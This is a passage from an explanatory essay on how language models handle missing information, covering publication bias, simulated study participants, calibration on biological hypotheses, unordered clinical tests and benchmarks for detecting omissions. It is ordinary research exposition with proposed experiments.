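Models were unreliable on harder tasks. When the training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions, models identified the pair more often than chance but still poorly. They also had about 5,000 training examples for each hidden city, whereas a real corpus may contain only a few hints about a secret, scattered among billions of unrelated pages. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and today's models are far more capable than either.

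Later papers describe other things that models learn without any document stating them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which models trained to choose risky options then described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of their training supported than from sources it contradicted. If the same is true of corporate reports, a corpus that includes later investigations that contradict them could lead a model to give less weight to a company's own account.

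Models can also overgeneralize from hints, so a model that uses them to fill a gap in its knowledge may fill it with something false. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century on other topics too.

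### Facts too obvious to mention

Some facts, such as that people breathe, are rare in text even though nobody hides them. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested how well early language models coped with this reporting bias. The models judged common but seldom mentioned events better than word counts would suggest, but they overestimated the likelihood of very rare events. Paik and colleagues (2021) studied the colours of everyday objects. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because readers expect bananas to be yellow. Text-only models gave colours that matched the ones mentioned in text more closely than the ones people see. Models that had also learned from images came closer to what people see.

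Images don't solve the problem when the missing information has to come from the caption. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines four things that people rarely put in captions: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, only about 0.1% of captions described relative positions, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

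OpenCLIP models, which learn to match LAION's images with their captions, did badly on questions about relative position, time, counting and negation. Most scored between 26% and 31% on relative position, where guessing would give 25%. On negation they scored about 12%, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Across 32 models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, extra computing power improved counting somewhat and negation very slightly, but didn't help with position or time. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't eliminate these weaknesses either, which suggests that people leave out the same things in many languages.

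Several commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 98% on position and 97% on time, though only 65% on negation. The gap is therefore not a permanent limit on what AI can learn. But these developers don't publish their training data, so the scores don't show whether the improvement came from scale or from data collected to fill the gap.

People supplied more of the missing information when asked for it. The researchers had people caption 100 images under different instructions. With the standard instructions from an existing dataset, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, those counts rose to 52 and 44. Requiring longer captions did not bring out the kinds of information people normally omitted. In a small training test, data rich in counting examples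 raised a model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%.

The captioners had left out these details only because nobody seemed to need them, so they had no reason to refuse. Better instructions are less likely to get information from a clinician who is protecting a patient or a company that is protecting itself, because they have already decided that readers shouldn't have it.

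### Which gaps a model can fill

A model could identify Paris because thousands of distances pointed to it and nobody had selected them to mislead. Suppose that in the coin task, by contrast, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but half of its tails never reach the training text. By the odds formula, 82% of the remaining flips are heads, and a model that learned from them perfectly would output that figure.

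Now suppose the flips are numbered. The numbering, like the company's count of its projects, shows how much is missing. Out of 1,000 flips, the text contains 700 heads and 150 tails, so 150 flips are missing. If another document says that the record-keeper never skipped a head, the model can work out that all the missing flips were tails and recover the true 70% rate of heads.

Evidence can also survive in another collection of text. Baidu Baike has no page on the June 4th Incident, but a model that also reads Chinese Wikipedia or English newspapers can learn about it. A larger Chinese corpus under the same censorship might not help at all. Adding other collections would not reveal the psychiatrist's suspicion, because it was never written down.

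Treutlein and colleagues' coin task could be adapted to test one-sided omission directly. Researchers would take flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and delete half the tails. They would keep the original flip numbers for one group of models but not for another, and tell both groups in a separate training document that the record includes every head. Models without the numbers should put the chance of heads near 82%. If models with the numbers moved towards 70%, they would have learned something from the missing flips.

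## Whether models expect too many positive results

Researchers publish null results less often than positive ones, so some null results go missing, like the tails in the coin example. A result is null if a test of a hypothesis finds no statistically significant effect, which usually means that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large 5% of the time or more. Publishing fewer null results, known as publication bias, could teach a model that most experiments find the effect they test for. Researchers have measured this bias more exactly than the omissions of clinicians or AI companies, and they have compared models' predictions with the outcomes of real experiments. But the studies described here did not remove null results from a training corpus to see whether a model became more optimistic, so the effect of publication bias on models' predictions is still an inference.

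### How many null results disappear

Counting missing studies requires a list of every study researchers ran. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) draws on such a list from TESS, a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers vet every TESS proposal in advance, so poor design is an unlikely reason for a study to go unpublished. According to *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors, researchers published about half of the 221 studies, including about 60% of those with strong results but only 20% of those with null results.

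Most of the missing null results were lost before a journal saw them. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites the finding that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of their null results. They were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result, so they must have written up more than nine in ten of those. On these rounded figures, about 60% of the written-up null results were eventually published, compared with about 65% of the written-up strong ones. Null results therefore went missing mainly because researchers deliberately left them unwritten, though some may have done so because they expected a rejection.

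Psychology journals contain even fewer null results than this filter would produce. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. For a registered report, the journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

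By the odds formula, a filter like the one in TESS, which favours strong results three to one, would turn a true rate of 44% into a published rate of 70%. Reaching 96% would take a ratio of about 30 to one. Something else must have contributed, and Scheel and colleagues suggest that ordinary papers also contain more false positives than registered reports. A researcher who tries five analyses and reports only the one that worked omits four results from the corpus and adds a false claim to it. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, in which case 44% is too low an estimate for psychology as a whole.

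Other fields have a similar surplus of positive results. Lee cites Fanelli's count of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share of positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites McGreivy and Hakim, who reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve fluid-flow equations. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of the standard methods.

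The filter also makes effects look larger, because a small study reaches significance only if it finds a large effect. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median effect size of 0.36 in ordinary psychology papers and 0.16 in preregistered ones, in which researchers had recorded their plans beforehand. The two groups studied different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that had learned the ordinary literature perfectly might predict effects about twice as large as a preregistered study would find.

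### Simulated participants find effects almost everywhere

Most tests of models use simulated participants. Researchers give a model the materials from an experiment and a short description of a person, ask how that person would respond, and repeat this for each person in an invented sample. They then analyse the answers as if people had given them.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 experiments from leading social science journals with participants simulated by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects (the effects of a single factor) and 46 to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. But where the original researchers had found no significant effect, the simulated participants produced one 68 to 83% of the time.

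Without those null studies, the models would have looked much better. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) describes a similar test on research into media effects, in which simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%). If the original effects had all been positive, a simulator that always found the expected effect would have reproduced all 111. In the experiments that Cui and colleagues used, a significant result in the simulation did little to predict whether the original study had found one. The two sets of percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a reproduced effect also had to point in the right direction.

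Some of the original null results may be wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that many behavioural studies are too small to detect effects reliably, and that few papers comparing models with people allow for this. A simulation might therefore find a real effect that the human study missed. But this could explain the whole 68 to 83% only if most of the null results were wrong.

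The simulated effects were also too large. Cui and colleagues measured them with Fisher's Z, a rescaled correlation, and found values two to three times those in the human studies. For a human correlation of 0.20, the simulated correlation would be about 0.38 to 0.54.

The economist Bickley describes a 2026 study in *Nature*, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models predicted the outcomes of many experiments surprisingly well. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants and compared its answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training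 data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered those results. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Yet the predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A strong correlation doesn't rule this out, because a forecaster who doubled every effect would have the same correlation as one who got them all right. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast effects directly instead of playing participants. For one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts. GPT-4 was therefore good at ranking the effects, but for the same reason as before, it might still have overestimated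 them all.

### Publication bias, or simulated people who are too alike

Simulated participants can show an inflated effect even if the model has no false belief about it. Researchers usually express an effect relative to how much people differ from one another, so the effect looks larger if simulated people differ too little. Inflated effects in simulations therefore don't by themselves show that models have learned to overestimate effects from journals, which also overestimate them.

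A simulation can turn a null result into a positive one even when the model estimates the effect correctly, if the simulated answers vary too little. For example, a message might raise support for a policy by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in an experiment with 100 people per group. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standardized effect is 0.2 and the result isn't significant (p = 0.16). If a model's simulation of the same experiment produces the same 0.2-point increase but a standard deviation of only 0.4, the standardized effect is 0.5 and the result is significant (p < 0.001).

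There is some evidence for this explanation. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on material from Many Labs 2, a large replication project, and found too little variation in its answers. Cui and colleagues also suggest that their models' data may have been less noisy than human data, since the confidence intervals were narrower.

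Publication bias is also a poor explanation for their numbers because they compared the simulated effects with published ones, which that bias had already inflated. A model that had only learned from the literature should reproduce the published effects at their published size, not two or three times larger. Ashokkumar and colleagues instead used preregistered experiments as their benchmark. We'd expect a model that had learned from ordinary journals to overestimate those effects, although simulated people who are too alike could also produce an overestimate if the effects were standardized.

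If models' expectations reflected the published record, the models should also reproduce published findings that later turned out to be unreliable. According to *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), models mostly failed to reproduce findings that had not replicated with people, but reproduced some of those that had. This counts against the simplest version of the publication-bias explanation. However, reports of failed replications are also published, so the models may have been trained on them.

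Newer models don't always exaggerate effects. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had three models imitate 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. After allowing for political affiliation, the label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. It explained 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 16.8% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the label's effect was about eight times as large for Llama as for people.

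Llama exaggerated the effect of the credibility label, but not people's preference for headlines that favoured their own side. People rated those headlines 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side, on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and practically zero for Llama. If Llama had learned a general rule that effects are large, it should have exaggerated this preference too. More likely, it responded strongly to the label because a label stands out in a short prompt, whereas a person may barely look at it. That is a third possible cause of inflated effects, separate from publication bias and a lack of variety. This was only one experiment, though, and the three models differ in much more than their training data.

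Several measurements would help to separate the two main explanations:

| Measurement | If simulated people are too alike | If the model has learned an inflated literature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups, in points on the answer scale | About the same as in people | Too large |
| Spread of answers within each group | Too small | About right |
| Effect size the model forecasts when asked directly | About right | Too large |
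| Inflation in fields with more publication bias | Same as elsewhere | Greater |

Both explanations could be true, in which case the difference in points would show how much of the inflation remained after removing the effect of the spread. An overreaction to prominent labels would also make the difference in points too large, but there is no obvious reason for the overreaction to be worse in fields with more publication bias. Lee proposes a similar comparison within medicine, which would use trial registries to find out how often trials really succeed, measure the publication bias of several subfields, and check whether models make larger errors where the bias is greater.

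Researchers could also restore the missing variety and see whether the effects shrink. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. If such a model still overestimated differences between groups, too little variety would no longer be a good explanation. But the training also teaches the model what happened in those 210 experiments, so smaller effects wouldn't prove that a lack of variety had been the problem.

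### Biological hypotheses, where models expected too little

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error when they asked models directly whether an experiment would support a hypothesis. They built their test from three large collections of biological results. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 related results, then gives the probability that a further experiment, whose result it can't see, supports the hypothesis. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were supported.

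Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the supported one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%, but their probabilities were much too low on average. Igoe and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

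This seems to contradict the idea that a positive literature makes models too optimistic, but the errors differed greatly between the three collections. The calibration gap in this table is the average difference between a stated probability and the share of hypotheses given about that probability that were supported.

| Hypothesis | Positive results in the source data | Gap, Claude Opus 5 | Gap, GPT-5.6-Sol |
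|---|---|---|---|
| A drug changes a gene's activity | About 9% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A cancer cell line needs a gene to grow | 9.7% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A genetic variant is linked to a trait | Nearly all | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The drug and gene data come from systematic screens, which keep every measurement, including those that show no effect. The genetic links come from a catalogue of published findings, which contains few negative results. Both models came closest to the 50% balance on the catalogue and fell far short of it on the screens, where positive results are rare.

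### When a low estimate is sensible

Someone who picks a gene and a cancer cell line at random should expect the cells to need that gene about 10% of the time. Igoe and colleagues raised this share to 50% in their test, but the standard instructions to the models left this out. A model that gave sensible probabilities for random pairs would therefore look far too pessimistic. Raising the share from 9.7% to 50% multiplies the odds by 9.3, so a hypothesis with a 30% probability among random pairs would have an 80% probability in the test.

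The true correction is less certain than that. Igoe and colleagues left out genes that nearly every cell line needs and kept those that between 2% and 50% of lines need, so 9.7% isn't quite the right starting rate. For the drug hypotheses, 9% is probably too high a starting rate, because it counts changes in both directions, while each hypothesis is about only one direction.

The models' pessimism may also have come from the prompt. In the drug test, 88% of the results they read were inconclusive, while the catalogue supplied mostly significant ones. Models also gave probabilities before seeing any results, and Igoe and colleagues have released their evaluation outputs, so other researchers can check whether those probabilities were already low. If so, the pessimism came from background knowledge or the wording of the task, rather than from the inconclusive results, which would be the cause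 if the probabilities fell only as those results accumulated.

Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made them worse at ranking hypotheses. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards worked better. Igoe and colleagues converted each probability to log odds, then multiplied it by one constant and added another, both estimated from hypotheses with known outcomes. This lowered the Brier score to 0.200 for Opus 5 and 0.206 for GPT-5.6-Sol with almost no change in the ranking, so most of the error had been in the scale of the probabilities.

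Those two numbers could show how much of the error came from the artificial balance. If the models were perfectly calibrated for random pairs, the multiplier would be 1 and the added number would be the natural logarithm of 9.3, or about 2.2. A different multiplier would mean that the models had also misjudged the strength of the evidence. Both frontier models showed signs of this, changing their probabilities more in response to each new result than the outcomes justified. Random variation in their answers probably makes this overreaction look somewhat larger than it is.

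### Training with a proper scoring rule

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to give better probabilities. They rewarded it using a strictly proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they actually believe. One example is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). A forecaster who believes that a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the penalty were the plain difference, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.

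The training largely fixed the calibration. Without written reasoning, the original model had an average gap of 0.31 and a Brier score of 0.334. After training, the gap fell to 0.03 and the Brier score to 0.193. Another version, which produced a probability directly instead of writing it out, put 82% of hypothesis pairs in the right order, more than either frontier model.

But the training hypotheses were also balanced 50:50, so the model may have partly learned just that half of them are true. When Igoe and colleagues trained models on two of the collections and tested them on the third, 58 to 86% of the improvement in calibration carried over, but essentially none of the improvement in telling good hypotheses from bad ones did. They suggest this may be because the collections all had the same balance. If so, the trained model would be far too optimistic about random pairs of genes and cell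 lines, where only about 10% of the hypotheses it gave a 50% chance would be true. And if researchers had withheld their null results from the training set, the scoring rule would have rewarded the model for expecting too many successes, just as training on the company's reports would.

The biological test therefore doesn't settle whether publication bias makes models optimistic, but it does show that they don't expect success everywhere. Models may err in opposite directions in psychology and biology because the fields differ, but also because the tasks do, since imitating a participant is very different from judging a hypothesis. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking models directly for the probability that each TESS experiment found a significant effect, including the experiments nobody wrote up.

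### A gap and an index

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems that do research will spread publication bias faster than people can correct it. The paper defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan assumes the first share is 92% and takes the second, 36%, from a project that tried to replicate 100 studies, which gives a gap of 0.56. The gap is 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan calls all of these order-of-magnitude estimates.

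The gap measures how often published claims fail to hold up, so despite its name, it doesn't measure missing null results. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 30 are true, and their experiments never err. They publish the 30 successes and hide the 70 failures. Every published claim is then true, so the gap is zero, but a model that learned this literature would expect every hypothesis to succeed. Hidden null results do contribute to the gap, but so do small samples and flexible analysis. A failed replication also doesn't prove that a claim was false.

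Chauhan also proposes an "amplification index" for a system that searches the literature, writes a summary and evaluates the result. Each stage has a multiplier for how much it favours positive evidence (1.4 for searching, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for evaluating), and the index is their product, 2.18. Chauhan did not measure these multipliers in any working system, but chose them with related findings in mind, such as one that models' summaries overgeneralized scientific claims in 26 to 73% of cases. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't represent a stage that corrects the bias, such as a search that looks for failed replications. Chauhan's lower multipliers still give an index of 1.33 or 1.52, but only because they are also set above 1.

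Chauhan's example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, would make a good experiment. Many early papers supported the idea, but a large preregistered study in many laboratories found little support for it. Researchers could ask a model to propose ways to improve self-control, giving it only the early papers in one condition and the later study as well in another. If the proposals relied on ego depletion in both conditions, the model would have failed to use a null result it had been given. If they relied on it only in the first, the search for papers would be the stage to fix.

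### Testing models on clinical trials

Lee proposes, but does not run, a more direct test of whether models overestimate success. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and show models only what was known at the start: the drug, the disease, the hypothesis, the phase and the design. The models would then estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects them to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed.

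A registry suits this question because it lists trials whether or not anyone publishes the results, like the public register of projects in the earlier company example. Models may also know that most drugs fail, since there is a published estimate, cited by Lee, that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never reach approval. Testing models on these trials would therefore show whether a model that can state this rate also applies it to individual cases.

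A second experiment would give models information about related trials before they make their forecasts. Some would get only successes, some only failures, some both, and some both with an explanation of each failure. Lee predicts that forecasts will be worse with only successes than with no information about related trials. The experiment would show how a selective record in the prompt affects a model, but not how one in the training data does. Lee also argues for training models on failed experiments.

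To measure optimism, researchers should change the main experiment to compare the model's average probability of success across all the trials with the share that succeeded. High probabilities for failed trials don't prove optimism, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives high probabilities to some trials that fail. One of Lee's main measures, how well a model ranks successes above failures, wouldn't detect optimism. Researchers should also use only trials that reported results after the model's training data ended, and they need to decide whether success means meeting the trial's main goal or getting the drug approved, which is much rarer.

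Selective reporting can also affect the registry sample. If researchers keep only trials with known results, and companies are slower to report failures, the sample will contain too many successes and an optimistic model will look accurate. The bounding method described earlier avoids this by also counting the trials with unknown results. If 200 of 500 trials succeeded, 200 failed and 100 have no reported results, the true success rate is between 40% and 60%. A model whose forecasts averaged 55% could be too optimistic or slightly too pessimistic, and only an average above 60% would show that its forecasts were too optimistic.

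## Whether models notice and interpret missing information

The material a model receives with a question can also have gaps. A hospital might ask a model to estimate a patient's risk of dying and supply a record with no lactate result, because no doctor ordered the test. If doctors order the test mainly for patients they are worried about, the missing result is evidence that they weren't worried about this one. To use that evidence, a model has to notice the gap and work out what it means.

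### What ordering a test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much doctors' decisions to order tests reveal about their patients. They studied 272 common laboratory tests and 669,452 people treated at two large Boston hospitals within one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), having had the test was associated with the chance of being alive three years later, whatever the result and after adjusting for age, sex and race.

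Having the test was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and with better survival for the other 22. Many of those 22, such as cholesterol tests, are part of routine check-ups, which people often attend when nothing is wrong. A missing test can therefore be reassuring or worrying, depending on why doctors usually order it.

The time of a test can predict survival better than its result. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among those tested at 4 pm, survival was 93.0% with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that hospitals also draw blood early so that results are ready for morning rounds. A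 4 am test may therefore simply indicate that the patient was ill enough to be in hospital, but the difference between hospital and outpatient care explained only part of the pattern.

The time between repeat tests also helped predict survival. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9%, compared with 97.4% for patients with an abnormally low count at least a year after theirs. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. The timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of them (68%).

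The data are from 2001 to 2006. Agniel and colleagues also deliberately used simple models, so timing might matter less with a full medical history. Still, the hour of a test reflects some of a doctor's judgment even if the doctor never writes it down. The timing of an appointment does too, as when the psychiatrist set one in one week instead of four.

Researchers who overlook these habits can draw false conclusions. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones, so a study that accepts only patients with plenty of data will select sick people. The circadian review describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar that came at least partly from more frequent testing of the sickest patients, though researchers first attributed it to biology.

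### Telling a model that tests are missing

A study by Columbia University researchers, released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, tested whether language models use such gaps. It used 500 coronary-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a version of the hospital database mentioned earlier. The models read data from each patient's first 48 hours in the unit, including vital signs and laboratory results, and estimated the probability that the patient would die there. The main comparison used models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

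The researchers tried four prompts. The first left missing tests out of the record, and the second listed them as "Not measured". The third asked the model to analyse why data were missing and whether that might be informative. The fourth explained that doctors had skipped the tests because the patient was stable, and told the model to "use the absence of measurements as a protective signal".

These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

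| Prompt | Log-loss | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tests left out | 0.533 | 0.260 |
| Missing tests marked "Not measured" | 0.534 | 0.260 |
| Vague hint | 0.568 | 0.283 |
| Explicit explanation | 0.426 | 0.177 |

Marking the missing tests made almost no difference, and the vague hint made the predictions worse. Larger models tended to raise their risk estimates in response to the hint, however many tests were missing. They apparently treated missing data as a reason for concern, although in this unit it was usually a good sign. Only the explicit explanation helped, and it gave the model the conclusion it was supposed to reach.

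Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. Its log-loss was 0.640 with the tests left out, 0.617 with them marked, 0.788 with the vague hint and 0.516 with the explanation. MedGemma, a version trained further on medical data, gained less from the explanation, improving from 0.643 to 0.595. It evidently hadn't learned from its medical training what missing tests meant in this unit.

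A model can state the right inference from missing information without changing its forecast much. In a related experiment, the Columbia team asked GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, whether a 42-year-old patient would stay in hospital for more than a week. When the prompt marked the missing tests and asked the model to reason about them, it wrote that the absence of a lactate test implied that clinicians "did not suspect severe sepsis or shock". Its estimates for this patient still remained between 30% and 35%, which may have been sensible because the other results were mostly normal.

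The researchers also gave models 20 or 50 examples of other patients with known outcomes. This greatly helped the smallest model, whose calibration gap fell from 0.446 with the explicit explanation alone to 0.145 with the explanation and 50 examples. But the 14-billion-parameter model became less well calibrated. When missing tests were left out, its gap rose from 0.260 to 0.338 after 20 examples and was still 0.284 after 50. Examples also made larger models too sure that some patients who died would survive.

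### Reading the gaps or lowering every estimate

The models might have learned from the explicit explanation how to interpret missing tests. But the explanation also described patients as stable, which could have led the models to lower every risk estimate. Because most coronary-care patients survive, lowering every estimate would by itself improve the scores of a model that overestimates risk.

Suppose 10 out of 100 patients die and a model gives each of them a 35% chance of dying. Its log-loss is 0.493 and its calibration gap is 25 percentage points. If it lowers every estimate to 20%, the log-loss falls to 0.362 and the gap to 10 points, although the model still can't distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk.

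A comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, suggests that a general reduction in estimated risk accounts for part of the gain. The Columbia team fitted one regression to the patients' measurements and another that also recorded which measurements were missing. With all the data, recording the missing measurements lowered the log-loss from 0.579 to 0.518, an improvement of 0.061. The explicit explanation lowered it by 0.107 for the 14-billion-parameter model and by 0.124 for Gemma. A general reduction in estimated risk is the easier explanation for gains this much larger, though a language model might also extract more from the gaps than a simple regression can.

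The 14-billion-parameter model, with a log-loss of 0.426, also beat the better regression. The regression is a weak standard, because its calibration gap was 0.276, which is surprisingly large for a method fitted to patients from the same unit. Predicting the average death rate for every patient, without reading any records, would give a log-loss of 0.325 if 10% of patients died and 0.423 if 15% did. The model therefore did worse than this forecast unless more than about 15% of patients died.

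Some evidence suggests that the model interpreted the missing tests. The explanation tended to improve predictions for the same patients whose predictions improved when the regression included missing tests. Merely marking the tests produced almost no such correlation. However, the explanation and the change to the regression probably both lowered the estimated risk for many survivors, so a general reduction could also produce this overlap.

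The calibration results can't show whether the models interpreted the missing tests or just lowered their estimates, since either would produce a smaller calibration gap. A control prompt could state that most patients in the unit survive, without mentioning missing tests. If it helped as much as the explanation of missing tests did, the models had probably just lowered their estimates. If the models are interpreting the missing tests, the explanation should also have little effect on their estimates for patients with complete records.

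Even a model that followed the explanation perfectly would sometimes be wrong. In the Columbia team's related analysis of hospital deaths, a missing red blood cell count was associated with lower risk, but a missing oxygen saturation reading was associated with higher risk. These estimates are hard to interpret individually because doctors often order tests together, but they fit the Boston finding that the meaning of a missing test depends on the test.

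### Finding a deleted line

The coronary-care models had a fixed list of tests, so a missing result showed up as a gap. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether models could notice what was missing. It gave them an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list the deletions. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code.

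The F1 score reaches 100% only if a model lists every missing item and nothing else. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, with 87.3% on poems, 95.4% on numbers and 30.9% on code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6% and GPT-4o 42.0%. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested found nearly all the added lines in poems and scored at least 86.2% on code.

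Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which parts of a text to use. The model computes a set of numbers, called a key, for each piece of text and uses the keys to find relevant pieces. A deleted line has no key, so attention cannot select it. To test this idea, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. Using a row of underscores as the marker also raised scores, but by less.

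The gain is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where each deletion is and how many there are. That information would also help a person comparing two long poems. Giving models the positions of the deletions in a separate list would help distinguish the two effects.

These scores are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's best models. The official results page, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original models in June 2026. Scores also depend heavily on the method. In a May 2026 entry on Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, part of a site that collects benchmark results, a system that used code with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on code changes. A simple program can compare two versions of a document line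 by line, so a model that can write and run one hardly needs to notice deletions by reading.

### Omissions without an original

Comparing versions requires an original, which someone reading a clinical note usually doesn't have. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied an intermediate case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Companies sell AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and they often use a second model to check the draft against a transcript. The transcript contains a fact missing from the draft, but in different words and among many details that a good note would leave out.

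Fox and colleagues paired accurate notes with copies that each contained one change. In 293 of the pairs they used for evaluation, they removed a fact, such as an allergy. In the other 202, they added or altered one. They tested eight ways of asking a model to grade a note. The model graded the changed copy lower than the accurate note in 79 to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one had been removed. Random guessing would give 50%. Asking about completeness, using a finer scale and averaging eight answers helped only a little. The difference was similar in a second family of models.

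Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

Models did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one than when they searched for omissions directly. The most sensitive version of this method, which also allowed the model more reasoning, flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of accurate notes. Models found it especially hard to notice that a fact was missing from its proper place when it appeared elsewhere in the note.

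Without a source document, the model has to come up with the missing item itself. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this by adding wrong entries to lists of acceptable answers or removing right ones. A frontier model detected wrong entries more often than it raised false alarms. For missing entries, its detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate on one set of lists and lower on another. Smaller models suggested about 1.1 additions per list even when nothing was missing, but when two entries were missing, they recovered them only 10 to 15% of the time.

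A psychiatrist's unspoken suspicion is even harder for a model to notice, because the model could list every fact in the note and the transcript without coming across it.

### The same note, redacted and silently shortened

Suppose the psychiatrist in the opening case had written "I suspect the start of a psychosis" and the hospital later removed the sentence before releasing the note. It could cover the sentence with a black bar:

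> Student, aged 20. Sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends. ██████████████████ Next appointment in one week.

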